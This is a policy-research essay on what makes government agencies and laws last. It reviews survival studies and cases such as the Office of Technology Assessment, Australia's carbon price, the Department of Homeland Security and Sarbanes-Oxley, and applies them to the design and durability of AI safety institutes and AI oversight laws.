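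Other researchers have only partly confirmed these results. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compared twelve studies of why public bodies survive, including work on Britain, Ireland and Hungary. Political turnover shortened the lives of public bodies in six of the eight studies that tested it, and having a regulatory function lengthened them in four out of five. Six studies tested whether a basis in law helped. Three found that it did, all using Lewis's American data, and the other three found no significant effect. The studies disagree about independence from the executive, and one on New Deal agencies found that insulation hurt their chances of survival for the first six years and helped only later.

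The ten-point advantage of a statute is an American estimate and may well not apply in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually repeal a law easily.

### The first dozen years

An agency's risk of being abolished also changes with its age. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argued that this risk should start low, rise, and then fall, because politicians need time to find out whether an agency is any good. The older view was that agencies are most vulnerable when new and grow safer every year as they gather allies.

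In their model, a politician who has just created an agency doesn't know how often it will bungle its work or act against its creators' wishes. The politician learns only from rare bad events, such as a scandal or a visible failure, because newspapers seldom report that an agency had a normal week. Each event adds to a running total of losses. The politician compares this total with the losses that an average agency of the same age would have caused:

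excess losses at age *t* = Z(t) − λt

Z(t) is the total so far and λ is the average agency's yearly rate of loss. The politician closes the agency when the excess first crosses a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency, because closure is practically irreversible and waiting gives the politician more information. Hardly any agency has time to cross the threshold in the first months. After some years, the bad agencies and some unlucky ones cross it. The agencies that remain are mostly good, and many of them will never cross it.

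To test this, Carpenter and Lewis used 398 agencies from the same data, leaving out those that were temporary by design. The risk of closure did rise and then fall. By one of their estimates, the odds of closure were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first. The timing of the peak is much less certain, and the article gives it as five years in the summary but twelve in the conclusion. In the most flexible version of the analysis, the risks in the second and fifth years were statistically indistinguishable, and even the difference between the first and fifth years was only marginally significant. The evidence supports only a broad range for the peak, from the second year to the twelfth.

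New agencies may also be safe at first because their founders usually stay in office for a year or two. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party in the House and the White House, the risk still rose and then fell. They could not rule out a third explanation, that agencies are cheap at first and become expensive.

A quiet first year is therefore weak evidence that a new AI body is safe from closure. CAISI will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election. The model also gives some support to designing a body carefully. A body that starts work with muddled duties and too few staff is more likely to have an embarrassing failure early, while politicians still know little else about it. However, Carpenter and Lewis did not test whether closures follow scandals, so this part remains theory.

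Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed in years of large budget deficits, although politicians usually justify closures as savings. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay and for moving its programmes, which tend to continue. The deficit finding is fragile because it weakened when Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of agencies founded in the same year, and Kuipers and colleagues mention a later study that found no such effect.

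### Staff numbers and flexible rules

Unlike this work, research on international organizations looks closely at an organization's internal makeup. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, followed 150 international organizations between 1815 and 2014. By the end, 36 had ended outright, 16 had been replaced by a successor, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was by the World Trade Organization, and nine had merged into an existing body.

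Debre and Dijkstra expected a flexible treaty and a large secretariat to help an organization survive. Flexible treaties had features such as clauses that let members amend the rules or withdraw, and large secretariats had more than 50 permanent staff. Only the size of the secretariat clearly mattered. In their full model, the risk of death for organizations with large secretariats was roughly a tenth of the risk for those with small ones. Only four large organizations in the sample died, three of them after enormous shocks: the League of Nations after the Second World War, the Rhineland Commission after Germany rearmed, and the Soviet bloc's economic council at the end of the Cold War.

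A large staff can look for compromises among quarrelling members, find new work when the old work runs out, and raise money from other sources. When the US announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency's staff campaigned for larger contributions from other governments and kept it running.

The effect is probably smaller than it looks. Governments may give more staff to the organizations they already want to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra do not claim to have shown which causes which. Their staff figures are also least complete for the organizations that died. Where they found no sign of a sizeable staff, they recorded the organization as small, which could make small organizations look more fragile than they were.

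Flexibility had no clear effect on how long organizations lasted, except that majority voting seemed to help after the first decade. About three-quarters of the treaties had clauses for amendment and withdrawal, so there was little variation to learn from. Still, organizations with amendment clauses did not end noticeably sooner in this sample, which is relevant to the worry that an oversight body that is easy to correct will also be easy to abolish.

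The comparison with AI institutes is limited, because ending an international organization usually takes agreement among several governments, while a single British minister could close the AI Security Institute. But an executive can provide staff quickly, without a new law. On this evidence, the British institute's early hiring may have helped it survive as much as a statute would have.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

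The Office of Technology Assessment is the closest American precedent for an AI safety institute, and it had strong formal protections. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise on science and technology, and legislators from both parties sat on its board. Because it was part of the legislative branch, it was exempt from the White House's budget review, the feature with the largest coefficient in the table above. Based on those two coefficients alone, an agency like it had about a 77% chance of surviving past age 23.

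The office closed in 1995, after 23 years. Republicans had won Congress the previous November, and their leaders presented the closure as a way to cut the legislature's own budget. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care, which they thought fell outside its original charter. Democratic majorities had allowed the expansion, but once they lost power, opponents only had to end the office's funding to close it.

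The office's protections limited the president's control, but the threat came from Congress. The features that Lewis studied all limit presidential control, and his theory predicts that an insulated agency lasts because it suits the middle of Congress. When the middle of Congress moved sharply in the 1994 election, the office lost that protection. Divided government usually helps agencies, but it didn't save the office when Bill Clinton was president and Republicans controlled Congress.

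It also seems to have lacked allies who would lose money if it closed. Its main customer, Congress, no longer wanted it. CAISI is slightly better placed because some AI companies want to keep it. But CAISI also depends on an annual appropriation, and unless a statute changes that, it could be closed in a similar way.

### What the numbers leave out

Lewis excluded research institutions, purely advisory commissions and offices too small to be listed in the government's directory. He might well have left out an AI testing office with a dozen staff inside a larger agency, so his figures apply to CAISI only by analogy. Kuipers and colleagues report that advisory bodies tended not to last as long as others, and a body that tests models and writes guidance is arguably more like an advisory body than a regulator.

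The data also count many reorganizations as terminations. When the US created the Drug Enforcement Administration, four older narcotics agencies disappeared, and all four count as terminations even though the government was strengthening drug enforcement. The Council on Economic Policy, created in 1973, lasted only a year before another board absorbed it. In some of the 250 terminations, then, the government kept or even strengthened the agency's work, so an agency's work is more likely to survive than the agency itself.

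Studies differ on what counts as the death of an agency. Lewis did not count a simple change of name, but some British researchers do, and by their rule the UK's AI Safety Institute died when it was renamed in February 2025. Partly because of such differences, yearly death rates range from 0.4% to 3.1% across the studies that Kuipers and colleagues compared.

Carpenter and Lewis did not count hollowing out because they considered it rare and usually soon followed by formal closure. That may have been true of the transport regulators they had in mind, but it is harder to believe about AI institutes, which depend heavily on a few specialists. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, yet it would still count as a surviving agency in these data. The four-year survival figures above are therefore closer to an upper limit on the chance that a body is still doing its job.

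The data end in 1997, long before the 2026 ruling on removal protection, so the small benefit of fixed terms may no longer hold.

The hardest problem is separating an agency's design from the politics that produced it, because popular causes get statutes and are also defended later. Lewis controlled for divided government at the founding, the size of the majority and several similar measures, and his results barely changed. But he lacked what he says would have been the ideal measure, an agency's support among the people it served. Some of the apparent benefit of a statute must come from the strength of the coalition that passed it. A sponsor who rushes an AI law through on a narrow vote should expect less than the ten points.

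## What makes a law hard to undo once its authors lose power?

After a law passes, its opponents can win an election and repeal or weaken it, and the organizations that lobbied against it usually still exist. The size of the original vote is a poor predictor of whether the law survives. Which parties voted for it and what people do in the years after it passes matter more.

### What later Congresses do with the laws they inherit

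*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, examined all 2,059 federal programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. Congress cut, altered and ended programmes at a higher rate after party control of Congress changed, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. For example, programme terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration.

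Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, said on a Niskanen Center podcast that in each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, and a 1% chance of ending outright. At those rates, between a third and two-fifths of programmes end or change substantially within a decade, but only about one in ten ends outright. These programmes are much more durable than the agencies in Lewis's data. However, most of them handed out money or services, so they had recipients from the start, whereas a law that makes companies test their AI models has no obvious recipients.

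Congress rarely repeals a major statute. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years, based on a search of old newspapers and reference works. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* explains that repeals are rare because the sponsors of a new law can add provisions to win votes, while the sponsors of a repeal can offer only a return to the old policy. People who would lose a benefit also tend to fight harder than people who would each gain a little from its removal.

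Ragusa and Birkhead also modelled how long laws survive before Congress repeals them. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned from a long time in the minority, and the two conditions reinforced each other. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015) gives the example of 1995, when Republicans had just won both chambers after decades as the "permanent minority". The model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal. One-party control of government was only a weak predictor, although it doubled the hazard for Lewis's agencies. The risk of repeal rises until a law is about ten years old and then drops sharply.

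Ragusa reports little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective, and regards politicians' complaints about bad legislation as mostly "cheap talk". Two more years of work on the definitions therefore probably wouldn't stop a united and hostile majority from repealing an AI law. Faults can still do harm, since a badly written law may achieve nothing while it remains in force.

### Does a big or bipartisan vote help?

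Patashnik cites Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that the whole majority party supported than one that half of each party supported, regardless of the total vote. A party that opposed a law as a bloc has a reason to stay angry about it and is organized enough to act on that anger.

A measure that barely passes can stay in place for a century. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter* compares US state referendums since 1900 that passed or failed by less than 2.5 percentage points. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the failed measures succeeded on a later attempt. Measures that barely pass or barely fail should be about equally popular, so the gap is good evidence that winning the vote itself makes a lasting difference. Referendums are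 a special case, though, because some states make it hard for legislators to overturn what voters have approved.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied amendments to significant US laws and found that laws were less durable when Congress passed them under divided government or when the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. They argue that a strong, unified coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from later change, while a diverse coalition cannot.

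The two results conflict less than they seem to, because amending a law isn't the same as undoing it. Maltzman and Shipan count a law as changed whether a later Congress strengthened or weakened it. A compromise between parties probably leaves matters unsettled, so Congress returns to amend it, but neither party has much reason to repeal it. A party-line law may need fewer amendments and still be the first law the other party attacks. Divided government also doesn't guarantee a bipartisan vote, and a party in full control can choose to seek one. An AI law's technical details will need updating anyway, so frequent amendment seems worth accepting in return for a lower risk of repeal.

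The effect of complexity is harder to judge. Maltzman and Shipan found that features of the law itself affected how likely it was to be amended, and a complicated law presumably gives later legislators more to correct. For repeals, a law's subject stands out more than its complexity. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

### How supporters accumulate

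Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a reform lasts when people and firms make investments that pay off only if it continues, and when its opponents lose the institutions through which they could restore the old order. Undoing the reform then becomes difficult, even for later politicians who dislike it.

Airline deregulation, one of the book's cases, shows both parts. In 1978 Congress voted to let airlines choose their own fares and routes. Over the next few years, airlines reorganized their networks around hub airports, cheaper carriers entered the market, and some older companies failed. Once the Civil Aeronautics Board had closed, anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to rebuild the agency and then take routes away from airlines that had bought planes to fly them.

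The tax reform of 1986 fared worse. Congress removed many special tax breaks and used the money to lower rates for everyone. Millions of taxpayers each gained a little, while the congressional committees that had granted the breaks kept their powers and the lobbyists who had asked for them were still employed. Later Congresses added new breaks year after year.

A law can also create its own opposition. In 1988 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act to protect older Americans from enormous medical bills. It funded this with an extra charge on the same people, which rose with income and began before many of the benefits did. Many better-off pensioners already had similar cover from former employers, so they noticed only the charge. Congress repealed most of the act the next year.

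The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, had a milder version of this problem. Patashnik points out that people felt some of its costs early, while its main benefits took three or four years to arrive. Republicans fought it for a decade, with different results for different provisions. Governors, hospitals and insurers defended the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and it survived. Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance. It also repealed two provisions that many economists had thought most important for controlling costs, a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to hold down spending. The law survived, but it lost much of its ability to control costs, which was one of its main purposes.

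The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is a difficult case for Patashnik's account. The act subsidized clean energy, and Smith School's *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Acts clean energy* (2025) cites an official projection of up to $730 billion in tax incentives and grants over ten years. Much of the money went to Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans signed a letter against "premature" repeal of the energy credits, and Ragusa thought the law had a good chance of surviving the Congress that began in 2025. In July 2025, Congress ended the tax credits for electric cars and set those for wind and solar power to expire years early. It kept support for nuclear power, energy storage and carbon capture.

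Ragusa was right that the act would escape wholesale repeal. But the law was less than three years old, and wind and solar companies' heavy investments did not protect their subsidies from a united party that had campaigned against them. Investment seems to make a law harder to reverse, but a determined majority will sometimes do so anyway, particularly in the early years.

### Australia's carbon price and its green bank

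Julia Gillard's Labor government in Australia created two climate policies within about a year of each other, and only one survived the next government. Gillard led a minority government that depended on the Greens and independents, and before the 2010 election she had promised that no government she led would have a carbon tax. In November 2011 Parliament passed a carbon price, which charged large emitters A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide from July 2012. In mid-2012 it also created the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public fund with A$10 billion to invest in renewable energy and energy efficiency.

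Australia's opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned to repeal the carbon price and won the election of September 2013. Parliament repealed it in July 2014, two years after it took effect.

The carbon price had few defenders with much to lose. Its cost showed up in electricity bills. The government returned a large part of the revenue through income tax cuts and higher pensions, but Abbott promised to keep the tax cuts and pension increases while abolishing the price. Households could therefore vote to lose the cost and keep the compensation. Firms had little at stake either. In the fixed-price years they could not save permits for later use, so nobody held a stock of permits that repeal would make worthless. (The American scheme for trading sulphur dioxide permits did let power companies save them.)

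Abbott's government tried to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation too, but the Senate, where it lacked a majority, refused. Clive Palmer, a mining magnate whose new party held crucial Senate votes from July 2014, agreed to end the carbon price but wanted to keep the corporation. In 2015 ministers tried to change its mission instead, by steering it away from wind farms and rooftop solar. The next prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, dropped the plan to abolish it. After returning to power in 2022, Labor gave the corporation about A$20 billion more.

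The corporation's design helped it survive. It made loans and investments on which it expected a return, so closing it would have saved little. Its borrowers and the private banks that invested beside it had reason to want it to continue. The founding act also guaranteed its money in yearly instalments, which made it difficult for ministers to cut off its funding through the budget. This fits Stuart Kasdin's finding, described on the Niskanen Center podcast, that American programmes survive better when their money comes through entitlements or the tax code rather than a yearly decision by Congress.

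The same politicians passed both measures at about the same speed, so neither the vote nor the pace of enactment can explain why only the corporation survived. But the corporation was also lucky, because Abbott's coalition would probably have closed it too if the coalition had controlled the Senate. The carbon price was also the larger target, since Abbott had campaigned mainly against it.

### The UK Climate Change Act

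Britain's climate law had a much broader coalition. The Climate Change Act of 2008 set a legal target for cutting emissions by 2050, made governments set five-year carbon budgets to meet it, and created an independent committee to advise on them. The House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to three. The Conservatives supported it in opposition and kept it after they took office in 2010. In 2019, Theresa May's Conservative government tightened the target from an 80% cut to net zero.

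In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to repeal the act, arguing that it raised energy costs. May criticized the pledge. Reform UK, the right-wing party that led most national polls at the time, also opposed the net zero target. The act remained law in 2026 under a Labour government that supports it, and the next general election is due by August 2029.

Cross-party support therefore kept the act safe from serious threat by either main party for about 17 years. That is a very good result, and the period includes the first decade, when American laws are most at risk. But a British parliamentary majority can easily repeal a law, so the protection lasted only as long as the parties agreed.

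The act mostly places duties on ministers. Wind farm developers invest because of other laws and long-term contracts that guarantee them a price for their electricity. A future government could repeal the act and leave existing contracts in place, which would give many of the companies that benefit from climate policy less reason to fight. An AI law that only required ministers to monitor risk and publish plans would have the same weakness. It would be fairly easy to pass with broad support, but few people outside government would lose money if it were repealed.

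### Super-statutes and the value of long debate

A few laws become so settled that repealing them is hardly thinkable. William Eskridge and John Ferejohn called these "super-statutes" in a 2001 article of that name. They define a super-statute as a law that sets up a new framework of principles or institutions, "sticks" in public culture over time, and comes to influence law well beyond its own text. Their examples include the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Endangered Species Act of 1973, and the Sherman Act of 1890, which founded American competition law.

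Eskridge and Ferejohn say that laws that are hard to undo usually follow a long public debate about a difficult problem. They add that long debate before enactment is not enough, because the law must also prove itself in practice until its early critics lose credibility. It does so largely through judges and agencies, who apply its general text to cases that its authors never considered.

Their own examples support slow consolidation better than slow enactment. The Sherman Act was short and vague, and for years the Supreme Court read it narrowly. Congress added two more competition laws in 1914, and the courts took decades to settle the original act's meaning. The Endangered Species Act went through Congress within a single year, with no votes against it in the Senate. Congress had already passed two weaker laws on the subject, but few legislators seem to have expected the new act's consequences,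 and the hard public argument came after it had passed. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the act required work to stop on a nearly finished dam to protect a small fish, and Congress responded that year by creating a way to grant exemptions. The American drug law of 1938 also gained much of its strength long after enactment.

The Civil Rights Act better supports the case for long debate. Its supporters had campaigned for decades, and it overcame a very long filibuster in the Senate. Even so, Congress gave the new employment commission little power at first and did not let it sue employers until 1972.

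Laws passed after long debate can also be repealed. Campaigners argued for a national ban on alcohol for decades before it was added to the US Constitution, which is about as entrenched as a law can be. The states ratified the ban in 1919 and its repeal in 1933. In Australia, both main parties promised emissions trading at the 2007 election, but Parliament repealed the carbon price in 2014. Eskridge and Ferejohn started from laws that succeeded, so their account can't show how often a long debate produces a lasting law. Serious public debate before enactment may well help, but a sponsor who passes a workable law quickly can still have much of that debate afterwards, provided the law lasts long enough.

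### Who would defend an AI oversight law?

Patashnik and his colleague Kent Weaver warn policymakers that a law is likely to struggle if it spreads its benefits widely while imposing large, immediate losses on particular groups. AI safety law comes close to this description. Everyone shares the benefit Leicht described, a disaster that doesn't happen, while most of the direct costs fall on a few frontier developers, who employ lobbyists and know exactly what each rule costs them. Unlike the old airlines, these companies show no sign of losing the means to fight back.

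Outside auditors would probably be the most reliable defenders of a law that required audits, because they would have hired specialists and built testing tools that have few other uses. But their customers would be the developers they audit, so they might fight harder to keep audits mandatory than to keep them rigorous. The law could then sustain a healthy audit industry while doing little for safety.

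Insurers have less at stake for now. They would invest if a law required developers to carry liability insurance, or if they came to rely on official incident reports to set their prices. Without such a requirement, an insurer that finds AI risks hard to price can exclude them from its policies.

Developers that comply are harder to predict. Repealing the law wouldn't recover the money they have already spent on compliance, so that spending gives them no reason to defend it. They would defend the law if it imposed costs on rivals that they had already learned to manage, or if the alternative were worse. For example, if a federal AI law preempted state laws, repealing it would generally let states enforce their own rules again, and companies might prefer to keep the one federal law they know. But preemption would also weaken the states, which are potential defenders of the law themselves.

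State officials can be good allies because they come from both parties and keep their jobs when control of the federal government changes. A federal law could direct the government to share its incident reports with the states that already require their own, and to help pay for the staff who read them. But this approach has limits. When Patashnik spoke in 2021, 12 states were still refusing to expand Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, even though the federal government would have paid most of the cost.

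A sponsor could also give the oversight body work that benefits particular organizations visibly and soon. Banks, hospitals and power companies would notice if a government office regularly warned them about software flaws that AI models had found. Developers already get something similar from the British institute's tests. This help may be less important than preventing a catastrophe, but the organizations that receive it can testify for the body at a budget hearing. However, a body that relies on such services for support may neglect work that doesn't benefit any particular organization.

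All this takes time, and a law is vulnerable in the meantime. A US law passed in 2027 would face three presidential elections in its first ten years. Public interest in AI will probably grow over the same period, which may make the law less likely to last. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter* finds that measures persist somewhat less when their subject attracts more interest after the vote. A sponsor can shorten this vulnerable period by starting audits and warnings in the first year instead of phasing them in after the costs begin.

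Patashnik recommends short expiry dates for programmes that quickly gain a vocal constituency, since their beneficiaries will demand renewal. He would give programmes with scattered beneficiaries at least a decade. If he is right, an expiry date would be safer on grants to AI testing laboratories than on the safety duties themselves.

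## What happens to institutions designed in a hurry?

A new institution has few defenders in its first years, when it must also survive whatever faults its founders left in it. If haste does serious damage, that should show in how long rushed institutions last and how well they work. Some closed within a couple of years, while others have lasted for decades but done part of their job badly throughout.

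### Sixty-three New Deal organizations

During Franklin Roosevelt's first term, Washington founded organizations faster than it ever had. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced all 63 federal organizations that began between 1933 and 1936 and were large enough to appear in the government's directory, a group it describes as "hastily conceived". Nineteen lasted five years or less, and 54% were gone within twelve years. Sixteen, about a quarter, still existed in 2007.

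Boin and colleagues put the equivalent twelve-year figure for Lewis's postwar agencies at 49%. The gap is small, and some of the New Deal bodies had only a temporary job. Eight handed out emergency relief and lasted about eight years on average. The comparison is loose, because the two studies count the creation and termination of agencies differently and nobody knows how carefully the founders of Lewis's agencies worked. Still, it gives no sign that agencies designed in a hurry end unusually early.

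Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83% of the organizations that ended, so most of them never faced a hostile government and were closed by the same party that had created them under Roosevelt.

To find out which designs lasted, Boin and colleagues recorded the features each organization had in its first two years. These included a basis in statute, a board instead of a single head, a place inside or outside a larger organization, closeness to the president, and an expiry date. They then estimated how much each feature multiplied the hazard rate, while controlling for wars, unemployment, the party in power and the kind of work the organization did. Some of the effects changed with age, and for those the model takes this form:

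hazard multiplier at age *t* = exp(b + c ln *t*)

For a board or commission, b is 3.45 and c is −1.85. At three years the logarithm of *t* is 1.10, so the exponent is 1.41 and the multiplier is about 4. In other words, a three-year-old organization with a board was about four times as likely to end in the next year as a similar one with a single head. By twelve years the sign has flipped:

| Feature | Multiplier at 3 years | Multiplier at 12 years | Age at which the effect reverses |
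|---|---|---|---|
| Board or commission | 4.1 | 0.3 | about 6.5 years |
| No larger organization above it | 2.0 | 0.4 | about 5.5 years |

These numbers are rough, since the formula taken literally gives a board thirty times the normal risk in its first year, which is more than 63 cases can support. The reversal is still plausible. An emergency body run by a committee may be slow to show results, and a body with no department above it has no minister to defend it. Once such a body has a record and some allies, its distance from politicians starts to protect it. A stand-alone AI commission founded after a scare might therefore need the most support during its first six years, when its formal independence helps it least.

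In the full model, neither a statute, an executive order nor an expiry date (which eleven of the organizations had) had a statistically significant effect on survival. The raw averages did differ. The 25 organizations that Congress created by law had lasted 37 years on average by 2007, compared with 23 for the rest, and the eight that rested on an executive or departmental order averaged under nine. The results on closeness to the president conflict, with one measure suggesting that distance hurt at first and helped later, and another suggesting the reverse.

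Every organization in the sample was founded in the same rush, so the study can show which designs worked despite the haste, but not whether founders who took more time would have done better.

Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, report little evidence that an organization's ability to adapt helps it survive, and cite work suggesting that adapting ahead of a change in the law may even shorten its life. This weakens the earlier advice of Boin and two colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2018 paper, that founders should design for adaptation because no combination of features guarantees survival. The 2018 paper's own study of 142 independent US agencies found that the number of agencies in existence affected an agency's chances of survival. In theory, agencies compete for the same money and political attention, so past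 some point each new one makes the others less safe. If that is right, a government that reacts to an AI scare by founding five small bodies may put all five at more risk than one larger body would face.

### The National Recovery Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission

The National Recovery Administration is the standard example of a rushed agency that failed. Congress passed its founding bill in about a month in the spring of 1933. The act let each industry write its own "code of fair competition", with rules on wages, hours and often prices, and the president's signature gave the code the force of law. Within two years there were more than 500 codes, far more than the staff could check or enforce.

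In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the case against a Brooklyn poultry business that had broken its industry's code under the National Industrial Recovery Act. The justices held that Congress had given the president power to make law with almost no standards to guide him, and had regulated local trade that was beyond federal power. More careful drafters might have fixed the first problem by writing standards into the act, but the second was harder to fix because the scheme depended on regulating local trade.

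The Court's ruling was only one reason the NRA ended. The act was due to expire three weeks later, and Congress was already quarrelling over whether to renew it. Other New Deal bodies survived defeats in the same Court. The justices struck down the first railway pension law that same month, and Congress passed a replacement by the end of the summer. The Railroad Retirement Board still exists. In January 1936 they struck down the tax that paid for the Agricultural Adjustment Administration's farm programme. Congress found another legal basis within weeks, and the administration lasted until 1945. Railway workers and farmers wanted their programmes back, but by 1935 few businesses or unions were willing to fight for the NRA's codes. Congress kept the parts that had support by putting union rights, and later a minimum wage, into separate laws.

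The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was created in the same two years and is still the main regulator of American financial markets. Its founders had done more preparation. The Senate began investigating Wall Street in 1932. A first law, in May 1933, made companies disclose their finances when they sold shares and left enforcement to an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission. The act that created the SEC followed in June 1934, so Congress had a year's experience of disclosure rules before it set up a specialist regulator. The SEC also had a much narrower job than the NRA, because it had to make companies tell the truth to investors rather than run the economy. It was also lucky that the Supreme Court did not rule on its most contested powers until 1938, by which time the Court had become far friendlier to the New Deal.

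Romano (2005), a sharp critic of hasty law, does not draw the apparent lesson from this pair of cases, that care produces better law. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, she agrees that the 1930s securities laws followed years of hearings. But she argues that the hearings were staged to build a case for regulation, that they dwelt on bankers' salaries and tax returns, and that later research found little of the fraud they blamed for the crash. She thinks the resulting regime has probably cost more than it was worth. Many scholars of finance would disagree, but if she is even partly right, long hearings do little for a law's quality when the people running them already know what they want to find.

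### The Department of Homeland Security

The last of the 47 agency terminations in the New Deal sample came in 2002, when Congress broke up the Immigration and Naturalization Service as part of creating the Department of Homeland Security.

A month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush set up a small homeland security office in the White House, but he resisted calls in Congress for a full department. In June 2002 he changed his mind and proposed a department much bigger than the versions then under discussion. A handful of aides had drawn up his plan in secret. Congress passed the Homeland Security Act that November, and most of the department's 22 bureaus joined it on 1 March 2003.

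In *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), Dara Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast argue that Bush came to support the Department of Homeland Security because he did not want to be on the losing side of a popular idea, and because a huge department also served aims unrelated to terrorism. Many of the bureaus moved into it had environmental or safety duties that his administration wanted to shrink. If they received new security work without enough new money, they would have to cut the old work themselves, without Congress having to vote for the cuts. Defenders of the old work would normally have blocked this, but few people were paying attention during the crisis.

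The Coast Guard, which was merged into the Department of Homeland Security, is their best evidence. Besides rescuing people, it polices fishing, oil spills and ship safety. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007), written for a liberal lawyers' group, reports that the Coast Guard's spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005. Across the department, the share of resources going to work other than homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006, while the total budget outside emergency funds stayed nearly flat. The White House had insisted that the merger cost nothing extra, although Congress's auditors warned that it could succeed only with substantially more money.

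The new department did not cause all of this. In Cuéllar's most striking figures, the hours worked by the Coast Guard's boats and aircraft fell by 43% for marine safety and 64% for environmental protection, but this was in the year up to March 2003, mostly before the move. Any government would have sent ships to guard ports after the attacks. The stronger charge is that the department's design made a temporary shift hard to reverse. Legislators of both parties had seen the danger, and a House committee had voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department. The final act included some language to protect the older duties, but it left the new secretary free to move resources away from them. It created special offices for drug enforcement and privacy, but none for safety or the environment.

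The department's worst public failure was its response to Hurricane Katrina in August 2005. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which led the response, had been independent until the merger. According to a policy comment from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, the new department's extra layers of bureaucracy and overlapping oversight changed Congress's influence over FEMA. But the Coast Guard, which was in the same department, rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, so joining the department had not stopped it from doing the work everyone still expected of it. Congress restored some of FEMA's autonomy the following year. By then, in *The Disaster after 9/11* (2006), the sociologist Charles Perrow had judged the whole reorganization a failure.

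Some of the faults lasted much longer. The department did not get a clean audit until 2013, and in 2025 its financial systems were still on the Government Accountability Office's list of high-risk programmes. Congress had also merged 22 bureaus without merging the committees that oversaw them, so the department's leaders answered to roughly a hundred committees and subcommittees. *Turf Wars* (O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) argued more than a decade later that this fragmented oversight was still making the country less secure.

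None of it put the department's existence at much risk. In July 2025 Congress gave it about $165 billion on top of its normal budget, mostly for immigration and border enforcement. A body can evidently become very hard to abolish while large parts of its original job go undone. An AI safety office will have to compete for staff with the main business of its host, whether that is a trade department or an intelligence agency, even if the statute promises that the office's work will continue.

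### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and its audit board

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of falsifying its accounts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon afterwards. In April 2002 the House of Representatives passed an auditing bill after one day of debate. The Senate's version stalled until the telephone company WorldCom admitted a larger fraud in June. The Senate then debated for a week under a rule that limited amendments, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

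The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. It also required every member of a company's audit committee to be independent of management, and required executives to certify the accounts. It barred executives from borrowing from their firms and auditors from selling their clients most kinds of consulting.

Romano calls these company rules "quack corporate governance". She says that reformers had been promoting several of them for years and used Enron's collapse to get them passed, although the rules had little to do with why Enron failed. In 2000, Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, had tried and failed to ban most consulting by auditors, and his ideas shaped the Democrats' bill two years later. Of the 16 studies of audit committees that Romano reviews, ten found no benefit from making every member independent.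 Such research was already available, but she found little sign that anyone in Congress had looked at it.

The costs also fell unevenly. In one survey, companies with revenue above $5 billion expected to spend $2.9 million each on the act's internal control rules. Those with revenue below $25 million expected to spend about $222,000, which was roughly fifteen times as much relative to their size. (Only ten small companies answered.)

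Defenders of the act concede part of this. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepts that it suffered from "uneven craftsmanship" but thinks it improved how companies are run, and attributes much of the hostility to academic ideology. Hart (2009), in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley*, agrees with Romano that the law came more from the public's need for action in a crisis than from any sound principle. The fullest reply, Coates and Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), reviews more than 120 studies. They found that financial reporting had probably improved since the act, though the research could not show that the act was the cause. Direct costs were substantial at first and then fell. They judged the evidence inconclusive, even after a decade, on whether the law did more good than harm.

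Costs fell partly because regulators could correct the most expensive rule, which made companies pay an auditor to check their internal controls. In 2007 the audit board replaced its detailed 2004 instructions for these checks with simpler ones, and most companies in a later SEC survey said the changes had cut their costs by a quarter or more. Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies in 2010, and in 2012 it exempted most newly listed ones for up to five years. Coates and Srinivasan argue that Congress had planned for this kind of loosening by leaving the details to the board. Romano is right, however, that the act made other rules harder to change, because it moved them from SEC and stock exchange rulebooks into a statute.

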